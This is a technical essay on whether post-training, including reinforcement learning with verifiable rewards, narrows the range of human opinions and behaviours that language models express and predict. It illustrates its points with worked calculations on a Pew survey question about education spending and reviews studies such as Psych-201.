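# Do capable AI models represent the diversity of human preferences?

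## What does it mean for a model to represent human differences?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build these models and offer them as assistants, which people use for facts, software and advice. Two competent people who work out the same sum should get the same answer, but they may disagree about how a government should spend its money, or which of two novels is better, without either having made a mistake.

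Developers have put a growing share of their training effort into mathematics, code and other problems whose answers a computer can check. A high score on these problems does not indicate whether a model still represents how people's values, tastes and choices differ. Measuring that requires separate tests, but "represent" must be defined first because researchers have used it to mean several different things.

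The answer matters in practice to researchers who simulate people and to designers of AI assistants. Social scientists and market researchers already use language models in place of human subjects. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, lists simulated economic games, preliminary user studies and marketing interviews, and imagines a Californian voter who wants to forecast the result of a ballot measure without a poll. If simulated respondents agree with one another more than real people do, the results will be wrong, sometimes in ways that an average doesn't show. Designers of assistants are concerned with disagreement among their users. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that a model that can't be steered away from one outlook is of little use to people who don't share that outlook.

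One survey question helps to distinguish the meanings of "represent". In December 2018 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people what priority they would give to increasing spending on education if they were deciding what the federal government should do to improve life for future generations. Jo reports that 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done. These shares are the public's response distribution. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 41* (2019) states that the survey covered 2,524 adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Responses differed widely by party. Pew Research Center's *Worries, priorities and potential problem-solvers* (2019) reports that 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called it a top priority (both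 figures include people who lean towards the party).

### How developers train a language model

Models are trained in stages, and the measure of success changes from one stage to the next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual order.

Developers first train a neural network to predict text. They run a huge amount of text through the network, which at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and they adjust it so that the actual next token becomes more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Lambert notes that a base model given a question about the capital of France may go on to ask about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions continue that way. He also gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the start of a sentence about who was president of the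 United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

When the same question appears many times in the training text with different answers, a model minimises cross-entropy, its training loss, by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the answers. Sorensen and colleagues therefore expect a base model to learn some of the variation in opinion among the people who wrote the text. Those people are internet users, a different population from the adults of any one country, and experiments are needed to test how well the expectation holds.

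All later training is called post-training. It starts with instruction tuning, which teaches the base model to respond to requests as an assistant would. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The loss is the same as before, but the text is far narrower. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the spread of answers in this text need not resemble the spread in ordinary text, since its compilers kept only helpful answers.

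The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices, so that it gives any answer a single score r. In the standard version the scores of two answers A and B fix the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

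If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, with roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 requests and reinforcement learning on 31,000. Each answer is scored on its own, so the score doesn't reflect how answers should vary over many occasions. Reward alone is highest when the assistant always gives the best-scoring answer, though the penalty discourages this.

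Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't use the learned judge. The model attempts a task, and a program checks the outcome. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the examples of checking whether a mathematical answer matches or whether software tests pass. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name in autumn 2024 for the last step in training Tülu 3. This step was a short run on about 10,000 problems, after training on about a million example answers and a million preference pairs. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used the method on a much larger scale for R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Even so, reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for its base model. Lambert reports that the computing power used for post-training has grown dramatically since.

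Current training recipes don't follow this order strictly. DeepSeek returned to training on example answers after the main run of reinforcement learning, then mixed verifiable rewards with preference rewards. Several 2026 models combine the skills of nine or more specialist models that their developers train separately. None of this lets a program check an answer such as "a top priority" to the education question, because there is no known solution to compare it with, as there can be for a numerical answer.

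### Stating a split, reproducing it, predicting a person

A model can handle the education question in three ways that people often confuse. It can state percentages when asked how American adults answered; 54, 34, 8 and 4 would be a correct stated distribution. It can answer the question itself a thousand times, perhaps with a different persona prompt each time (a description of a person for the model to answer as), and the tally of its answers can come out near 538, 340, 82 and 39. Or it can predict one respondent's answer from what is on record about that person.

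Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call stating the percentages "estimation" and producing divided answers "emulation", and they suspect that much of the conflict among published results comes from mixing the two. They tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about economics. For emulation, the models gave free-text interview answers, which another model sorted into Pew's categories. The base models came closer to the public at emulation in every comparison, while the post-trained models were generally better at estimation. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), the post-trained model in the largest pair, both versions of Olmo 3, had an average error of 0.19 at estimation and 0.43 at emulation. The base model's errors were 0.22 and 0.27. Nobody outside the companies that make the strongest commercial models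 can tell whether the same trade-off holds for them, because the companies do not release the base versions.

A model can describe a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. When asked for a random whole number between 1 and 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. On 100 Pew questions, answers collected through 100 personas had an average error of 0.46 on the same scale, compared with 0.22 for percentages the model stated in a single call. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but five other model families also tended to repeat one number.

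Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had already named this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They measured it as the percentage increase in error when a model writes out thirty sample answers instead of stating the shares. The gap ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Anthropic's Opus model of the time, which was also the most accurate of the five models at stating shares. How accurately a model describes a population is therefore a poor guide to how well it can imitate one.

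Predicting one person's answer is a different goal from matching the population, and the two can conflict. A model that draws its answers at random in the public's proportions matches the population exactly, but it predicts the answer of a respondent about whom nothing is known about 41% of the time (the sum of the squared shares). A model that always says "top priority" is right 54% of the time, so it predicts individuals better, although its answers leave out the other 46% of the public. Information about the person, such as party, changes the odds, since "top priority" is right for 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) conclude more generally that a model can predict individuals accurately without covering a population's views, and can match a population without giving a particular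 user a suitable answer.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues supplied the vocabulary for describing what a model should aim to do when people disagree. They distinguish three aims and call each a kind of pluralism.

Distributional pluralism is the kind closest to the survey tests. A model has it when it is as likely to give each response to a prompt as a chosen population is. On the education question, it would say "top priority" in about 54 runs out of 100 and "should not be done" in about four. This is a standard for emulation, so a model that recites the percentages correctly but says "top priority" every time does not meet it. The standard also depends on which population is chosen, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that for a general assistant it is unclear whose distribution should be the target. Proportional answers have drawbacks even with the right target. The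 model will often repeat a common opinion even if it is harmful, and its answers will vary between runs, which is a problem for uses such as customer support, where a company wants consistent replies.

Overton pluralism concerns what goes into a single response. Political scientists use "Overton window" for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues use it for the set of all reasonable answers to a question, and call a response Overton-pluralistic when it covers the whole set. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. An assistant would lay out the case for putting education spending first and the case for ranking it behind other needs. It might also include the case against any increase, but only 3.9% of Americans chose that answer, and the definition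 sets no minimum size for a significant swath. If the threshold is too low, the response creates false balance by giving a fringe view equal standing with a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but add that current models are not good at this.

Steerable pluralism applies when a user or developer names a perspective, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. A model is steerable towards a set of perspectives if its response under each one faithfully reflects it. For example, if a user asks for the view of a voter whose chief worry is the national debt, the answer should follow from that worry. Reflecting a perspective faithfully is harder than just responding to it. A model that opposed education spending whenever it saw the word "Republican" would be responding to the label but misrepresenting many Republicans. More than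 a third of them called increased education spending a top priority, and Pew found that poorer Republicans favoured it more than richer ones did. Sorensen and colleagues warn against oversimplifying people in this way. Someone must also decide which perspectives a model should decline to adopt.

A single system may serve more than one of these aims, but it can hardly do so in the same reply, since a one-word answer sampled in proportion to how many people would give it cannot also describe the range of opinion.

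Wu and Bodhwani add that anyone making such a claim must specify which people the model is compared with, and whether it is compared with them as a whole or group by group. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose option A at rates of 80% and 20%, and a model reverses the two rates. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but its figure for each group is off by 60 points. A model could make a milder version of this error on the education question. If it put "top priority" at 54% for both parties, it would match the national figure but miss the Democrats' figure by 12 points and the Republicans' by 18. Research so far covers the three aims unevenly. Of the 29 works that met Wu and Bodhwani's strictest criteria, only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of those four looked at separate countries or groups.

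### Measuring the distance

To compare a model's answers with the public's, researchers most simply use total variation distance, the scale behind the error figures above. For each possible answer, take the difference between the model's share and the public's share, ignore the sign, add the differences up and halve the total:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here p is the public's distribution and q is the model's. The result is the smallest fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for its distribution to match the public's. A model that always says "top priority" would have to change 46 answers in every 100, so its distance from the public is 0.46. A uniform guess, with 25% on each answer, is off by 28.8, 9.0, 16.8 and 21.1 percentage points, and half the total gives a distance of 0.38. The uniform guess is therefore closer to the public than the model that always gives the most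 common answer. Meister and colleagues found the same order across their benchmark, with an average distance of 0.36 for the uniform guess and 0.71 for always choosing the most common answer.

The table applies this and two further measures to the education question, for five imaginary models.

| Model's answers (top / important / lower / should not) | Total variation distance | Entropy, in bits | Negative log-likelihood, in bits per person |
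|---|---|---|---|
| The public's own shares (54 / 34 / 8 / 4) | 0 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| The two largest shares swapped (34 / 54 / 8 / 4) | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| Uniform guess (25 / 25 / 25 / 25) | 0.38 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Nearly always "top priority" (97 / 1 / 1 / 1) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 3.09 |
| Always "top priority" (100 / 0 / 0 / 0) | 0.46 | 0 | infinite |

Entropy measures how evenly one set of answers is spread, without comparing it to any other set. The formula is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It gives 0 when every answer is the same and, with four options, 2 bits when all are equally common. A drop in entropy is the usual sign of mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on one or a few options even though many are valid. But low entropy is a fault only where the public's entropy is higher. If nearly everyone agrees, the model's answers should be concentrated too. Equal entropy also doesn't mean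 that the model's answers match the public's. The model with the two largest shares swapped has exactly the public's entropy but is wrong about what most people think. It is still much closer to the public than the model that always gives the majority's answer.

Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer a respondent chose, averaged over respondents. Lower is better. Without information about individuals, the best possible score is 1.49, the entropy of the public's answers, and a model can score lower only by distinguishing between people. The measure therefore suits records of individual choices, such as the Psych-201 collection of behavioural experiments, whereas a benchmark of group answers such as SimBench can use distances between distributions. Negative log-likelihood also penalises overconfidence far more than total variation does.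 The model that answers "top priority" 97% of the time is only slightly worse than a uniform guess by total variation, but much worse by negative log-likelihood, because it gave a probability of 1% to answers that nearly half the public chose.

Total variation ignores the order of the answers, so it is the same whether a model moves ten points from "top priority" to "should not be done" or to "important". Grief-Albert and colleagues and Jo also report Wasserstein distance, which is larger for the longer move. Small samples also add error. Meister and colleagues calculated that even thirty answers drawn from the correct distribution would be an average distance of 0.115 from it. The human shares are estimates too, in this case of what Americans thought in 2018.

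The largest differences in measured distance can come from how testers get a model's answers. Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4's distance from the human groups was 0.55, worse than a uniform guess, when they used its next-token probabilities, and 0.23 when they had it state percentages. A reported distance therefore means little unless the reader knows which method the testers used.

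## Why might training on problems with correct answers narrow what models express?

Text prediction penalizes a model for ruling out uncommon answers, but reinforcement learning does not. If a base model gave no probability to "should not be done" on the education question, its loss would be infinite as soon as the training text contained that answer. In reinforcement learning, a model is scored only on the answers it gives, so dropping an answer that scores below average raises its average score, however many people hold that view.

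Researchers usually describe this contrast with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on which comes first. *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) explains that text prediction minimises the "forward" divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the distribution of answers in the data and q is the model's. This averages over the answers in the data, so it pushes the model to cover all of them. The "reverse" divergence, Σ q log(q/p), averages over the model's own answers. A model that always says "top priority" is infinitely far from the public by the forward measure but only 0.62 away by the reverse one (ln(1/0.538), where 0.538 is the public's share for that answer), because answers the model never gives drop out of the sum. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to explain why instruction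 tuning made models worse at predicting answers to questions that divide people, though better where people agree.

### What reward and penalty produce together

Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability for answer y, π(y) the new probability, R(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

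J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the reverse KL divergence from the base model. To find the maximum, move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1, so divide them by their total, Z, to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

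The objective becomes J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on the model, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when the model matches π*, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof, though the result is older.

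Suppose a base model reproduces the public's answers to the education question exactly, and a grader gives 1 for "top priority" and 0 for anything else. At β = 1, the weight of "top priority" is multiplied by e, about 2.72, and rises from 0.538 to 1.46. The other three answers keep their combined weight of 0.46, so the share of "top priority" rises from 53.8% to 76% (1.46 out of 1.92). At β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴, about 55, and the share is 98.5%.

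| Strength of penalty | Top priority | Important | Lower priority | Should not be done | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 53.8% | 34.0% | 8.2% | 3.9% | 1.49 |
| β = 4 | 60.0% | 29.5% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.40 |
| β = 1 | 76.0% | 17.7% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 1.05 |
| β = 0.25 | 98.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.13 |
| β = 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At β = 1, the 76% mixture in the table gives the highest reward after subtracting the penalty, at 0.76 − 0.105 = 0.655. A model that always output "top priority" would receive the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.62, for a net of 0.38. A model that kept the base shares would receive a reward of 0.54 and no penalty.

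So β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the base model, and collapse is a matter of degree. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. As long as β is above zero, no answer that the base model could give disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true in a strict sense, but at β = 0.25 "should not be done" comes up about once in 765 answers, compared with once in 26 before training, and a researcher with a few hundred simulated respondents might never see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the first term of the objective, because maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it.

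In practice the penalty is often tiny. GX-Chen and colleagues treat 0.001 as a common value for β. If two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, that value makes it more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Some developers leave the penalty out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), sets it to zero in experiments on about 7,500 mathematics problems. The Allen Institute did the same in the verifiable-reward stage of Olmo 3, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Without the penalty, the base model affects the result only as the starting point for training.

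### Is the objective "designed to mode collapse"?

In 2026, GX-Chen and colleagues published *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The title is broader than the result. In the abstract of the conference version, they limit the claim to "common settings", such as low β and equal rewards for correct answers. They argue that in these settings the optimum tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region, whatever algorithm the developers use. The low-β part of the claim follows directly from the formula, as the lower rows of the table show. The upper rows show that a strong penalty avoids the problem.

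The case of equal rewards depends on what one means by collapse. For any two answers a and b, the optimum gives

π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

If two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1, so their ratio stays the same as in the base model for any β above zero. This is why "important" remains about four times as common as "lower priority" throughout the table. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a failure, because correct answers that were rare before training stay rare. They call a distribution multimodal only when every high-reward answer has a high probability. That is a sensible standard for mathematics, where an unusual proof may be as good as the usual one, but a poor one for opinions. If a grader accepted all four answers to the education question equally, the optimum would keep the base model's split of 54, 34, 8 and 4, which matches the public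 exactly but doesn't meet their definition of multimodal.

In the researchers' experiment, training narrowed the model's answers more than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model was already more likely to pick. The runs that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum, because under the formula, the likelier of two equally rewarded answers remains likelier. Something in the training process must therefore add to any narrowing caused by the objective.

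One possible explanation is that training reinforces the first good solution the model happens to find and then stops exploring alternatives. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a paper at the ICML conference, argues this and attributes it to the reverse KL divergence penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues think the direction of the penalty matters less than its strength, β, and the size of the rewards. The education question supports their view. Their formula for a forward penalty puts "top priority" at 73% when β is 1, 90% when it is 0.25 and 99.5% when it is 0.01. Answers concentrate more slowly than under a reverse penalty as β falls, but nearly all of them still end up on one option.

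Developers who care mainly about mathematics may not mind this narrowing. In tests on a small model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reported better results with the reverse penalty than with the forward one, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful for mathematical reasoning.

### Many raters, one score

Even when graders disagree with one another, a model can lose reward by representing their range of opinions. Suppose an answer to the education question receives a reward of 1 whenever it matches the opinion of an American drawn at random, and 0 otherwise. "Top priority" then averages 0.538, and "important" averages 0.340. A model that gives each answer as often as the public does averages about 0.41, so it would get more reward by always answering "top priority."

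A penalty reduces the effect. If the base model starts with the public's shares, the optimum under this reward puts "top priority" at 60% when β is 1, 76% when it is 0.25 and 92% when it is 0.1. These figures are lower than with the fixed grader, but all exceed the public's 54%.

Using many raters doesn't prevent narrowing, because the objective averages their scores. The order of averaging over people and answers doesn't change the total, so a thousand raters with different tastes have the same effect as one rater who holds their mean scores. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) makes the point about reward functions in general. It states that ordinary training on a varied set of them often collapses a model to "average, non-specialized behaviour", and that without a penalty there is always an optimum that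 consists of one answer.

In RLHF the averaging happens earlier, inside the reward model, which gives each reply a single score. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a reply that puts education spending first and 40 prefer one that puts the national debt first, the best-fitting scores under the formula in the previous section differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.405. The model would learn the same gap from 100 undecided raters who each chose the first reply 60% of the time, so the scores don't show whether the raters disagreed with each other or were all undecided.

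If the base model already gave the two replies in a ratio of 60 to 40, training then counts the majority a second time. The optimal model gives the first reply 69% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.25 and 99% at β = 0.1. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF with a single reward amplified majority preferences until they were almost completely dominant. A reward model scores the reply together with the request, so it can score the same reply differently for a user who mentions being worried about the debt. But it averages over whatever the request leaves out, and most requests include almost nothing about the person.

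### From mathematics to values

All these calculations assume that training scores answers to the education question. Training on mathematics doesn't, and this is the weakest step in the argument. The objective is a sum over requests, so it doesn't include a request that never appears in training. If all the answers to a request earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the base model's share of each answer. Any effect on opinions has to come through the network's weights, which are the same for every request. The spillover hypothesis is that an adjustment that makes a model more decisive about algebra might also make it more decisive about education spending.

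Training on some reasoning problems seems to reduce the variety of a model's answers to others. The usual algorithm for verifiable rewards is GRPO, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that entropy collapses rapidly under GRPO and that the highest training rewards coincide with the lowest entropy. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that trained models gave fewer distinct answers than the base model even on problems they had not yet solved, where no correct answer had earned a reward. If training on each problem affected only that problem, the unsolved ones should have kept their variety.

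Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a version of Qwen2.5 on about 17,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on programming and following instructions as well as mathematics. Entropy also fell on prompts from outside mathematics, though by less than on mathematical ones. This is evidence that the effect spreads beyond mathematics, but it doesn't show that training narrows the opinions a model expresses. Neither of the outside tests was about values, and entropy was measured on the model's predictions over the text of the prompts, which can become more concentrated without the answers doing so.

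Jin and colleagues also found that a model trained with verifiable rewards can get better at mathematics without losing entropy. In one run, they added a bonus for entropy that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its level before training. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of the model trained without the bonus.

Karouzos and colleagues came closest to testing whether this kind of training narrows the values models express. They used Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute has released at each stage of its training, along with versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers from each model to each of a set of prompts from PRISM, a dataset that includes contested topics, and measured how far the answers differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The base model scored 0.408.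 After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone it scored 0.393, and a version with a longer run scored 0.398. The full reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, scored 0.091.

Almost all of the drop in Think's score came before the model received any reward. The score fell to 0.100 when the Allen Institute trained the model to imitate about 2.3 million written reasoning examples from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The later stage with verifiable rewards raised it only from 0.089 to 0.091. Imitation uses the same training objective as ordinary text prediction, but that objective preserves only behaviour that appears in the examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, when the training data come from only some of the original clusters of behaviour, the best fit gives the missing clusters no weight.

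Training on correct answers could therefore narrow opinions indirectly, by shaping the teacher models whose style later models copy. Karouzos and colleagues did not test that link, and the results for Olmo 3 Instruct, the ordinary assistant, suggest that reasoning models are not the only cause. Instruct learned to imitate examples from a wider range of sources, and it scored 0.141 after that stage. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers then lowered its score to 0.096, and it finished at 0.090, level with Think.

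These results count against direct spillover, but the test was weak. The versions that skipped imitation solved between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The reinforcement learning barely changed the models' mathematical ability, so it could hardly have changed their answers about values, and the companies behind the strongest models now use this kind of training on a much larger scale. The measure is also imperfect because two very similar answers can take opposite sides. When Karouzos and colleagues used a separate model to look for contradictions, Think's answers to PRISM prompts still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's did not. They could not tell whether Think was expressing several viewpoints or was merely inconsistent.

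### Narrow answers and lost knowledge

A model whose default answers have narrowed may still be able to describe the views it no longer expresses. GPT-4o did this when it answered A every time but correctly described the 70–30 split it was supposed to follow. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern across instruction-tuned models. The percentages these models stated were consistently closer to human answers than the probabilities they gave to the options. In a statistical breakdown, Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning directly added 6.46 points on their 100-point scale, probably by improving instruction-following, and removed 1.74 points by lowering entropy. They asked the tuned models for percentages but read the base models' answers from token probabilities, so some of the gain may come from this difference in measurement.

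The formula for the optimum rescales the base model's probabilities without erasing them, so anyone who knew the rewards and β could recover the original probabilities. But Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that, in practice, training with verifiable rewards often reduces a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, even as its first attempts improve, and that models often lose skills they had before. The trained models in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* also eventually solved fewer problems than the base model. Karouzos and colleagues found no such loss on school mathematics, where all their models solved between 94% and 97% of the problems within 16 attempts.

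The evidence is thinner for opinions. Making Think answer without its written reasoning raised its score on the PRISM prompts only from 0.091 to 0.102, so the narrowing doesn't come from the reasoning format, and users can't undo it by switching the reasoning off. Karouzos and colleagues did not ask the models to estimate how people divide on these topics, which would have shown whether the models could still produce the missing views when asked.

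## Does post-training make models less like people?

A narrower set of answers does less harm if it still contains the answers people are most likely to give. Checking this requires records of what people did. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gathered many such records and used them to compare base models with their post-trained versions.

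Their collection, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Researchers sent in the data after a public call on social media. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. In one experiment, participants saw compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed and another if it didn't. In others, they chose between lotteries, judged moral dilemmas about vehicles, or learned by trial and error which option gave the best rewards.

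Binz and colleagues score a model by running a transcript through it and averaging the negative log-likelihood of the person's responses. The transcript is continuous, so when a model predicts a person's fiftieth choice, its input includes the previous forty-nine. They compute all scores on participants they had set aside for testing, a tenth of each dataset up to a maximum of 100 people.

The main comparison covered the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 model families. Across families and sizes, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model from an older generation, was the best predictor overall, partly because Alibaba has not released base versions of its larger new models.

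The transcript format might have caused the difference, because it gives the model a text to continue, which suits a base model. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran the instruction-tuned models with their chat templates, the markers that developers put around each message in a conversation. The templates made the predictions worse, most of all for Qwen3. The main results leave the templates out, so they probably understate the loss in ordinary use, where conversations go through a template.

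### A small loss that grows

Binz and colleagues measured the loss with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread). They calculated d for each experiment, and the average across experiments was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models, which can take images as well as text.

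All three effects are very small, since the usual rule of thumb counts 0.2 as small. Suppose the losses, measured in natural logarithms, had a standard deviation of 1. A response with a probability of 50% under the base model would then typically have about 45% under an instruction-tuned model, 43% under a reasoning model and 47% under a vision model. This difference would be too small to notice in a single prediction. It matters more to a researcher who simulates thousands of participants, because a larger sample averages out random errors but not a consistent bias.

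The larger figure for reasoning models is only weak evidence that training on correct answers in particular causes the loss. Reasoning models often go through other kinds of post-training too, as Olmo 3 Think did, and the loss also appears in models without reasoning training. Further training does not always have this effect. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, which was trained on human responses, predicted people better than its base model did.

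The gap has widened in Qwen, the one model family where Binz and colleagues tracked it across generations. Each new generation of Qwen base models predicted people better than the last, but the average d for instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The instruction-tuned models may also have improved, but more slowly than the base models. Binz and colleagues suspect that recent developments in post-training widened the gap, but a trend in one company's models can't show which development is responsible.

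Binz and colleagues did not test any closed frontier models because their comparison requires the base versions. It is unknown whether the gap has kept growing in closed frontier models.

The loss appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and in reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language. On reasoning tasks, people rely on shortcuts and have biases. A base model may pick these up from text, and later training may replace them with correct answers. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test either.

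Many of these tasks have correct answers, such as deciding whether "bunkpunk" is a word. A model that gets worse at predicting people's answers to such tasks has mostly got worse at predicting their mistakes, which is little evidence of how it represents their values. Psych-201 also covers moral dilemmas, attitudes to risk and choices between money now and money later. Models get worse at predicting people in these domains too, though the largest losses are elsewhere.

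### More than overconfidence

People's responses are noisy and negative log-likelihood penalises overconfidence, so post-trained models might score badly just because they are more deterministic. If that were the only cause, their most likely answer would match the base model's, and they would predict people's choices correctly just as often. Binz and colleagues tested this on the experiments with a fixed set of options by counting how often each model's most likely option was the one the person chose. The post-trained models were less accurate than the base models in all three families, so Binz and colleagues conclude that greater determinism can't be the whole explanation.

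The conclusion holds, but accuracy doesn't measure how much of the loss comes from overconfidence. On the education question, a model that answers "top priority" 97% of the time, with 1% on each other option, is right about 54% of people, as often as a model with the public's own shares. But its loss is 3.09 bits per person, compared with 1.49. Flattening its answers until "top priority" falls to 54% and each other option has about 15% lowers the loss to 1.73 bits. Overconfidence therefore accounted for about 85% of the excess loss, and the rest came from spreading the remaining probability evenly over three answers that aren't equally popular. Accuracy doesn't reflect either problem, because it stays at 54% unless the model's most likely answer changes.

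Researchers can separate the two causes by using temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities, to minimize each model's loss and then comparing the remaining losses. As *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out, temperature scaling can't move probability to answers that a model ranks low, so any remaining loss must come from something other than overconfidence. Binz and colleagues do not report this calculation for Psych-201.

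Exam studies suggest that overconfidence could account for much of the loss of human likeness after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions. The tuned versions answered more questions correctly, but their stated probabilities were a worse guide to how often they were right. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) applied temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence, to exam questions and compared the results with real test takers' answers. After the adjustment, instruction-tuned models came slightly closer to the test takers than base models did. Exam questions have correct answers that many people know, so these results may not carry over to choices about risk or money.

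### Where post-training helps

In one test, post-training usually made models worse at predicting what people do in games with several rounds. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in such games. In bargaining, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round, and the model predicts whether the person accepts. The researchers measured how strongly each model's probabilities correlated with what people did. Excluding comparisons where neither model's predictions were useful, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22.

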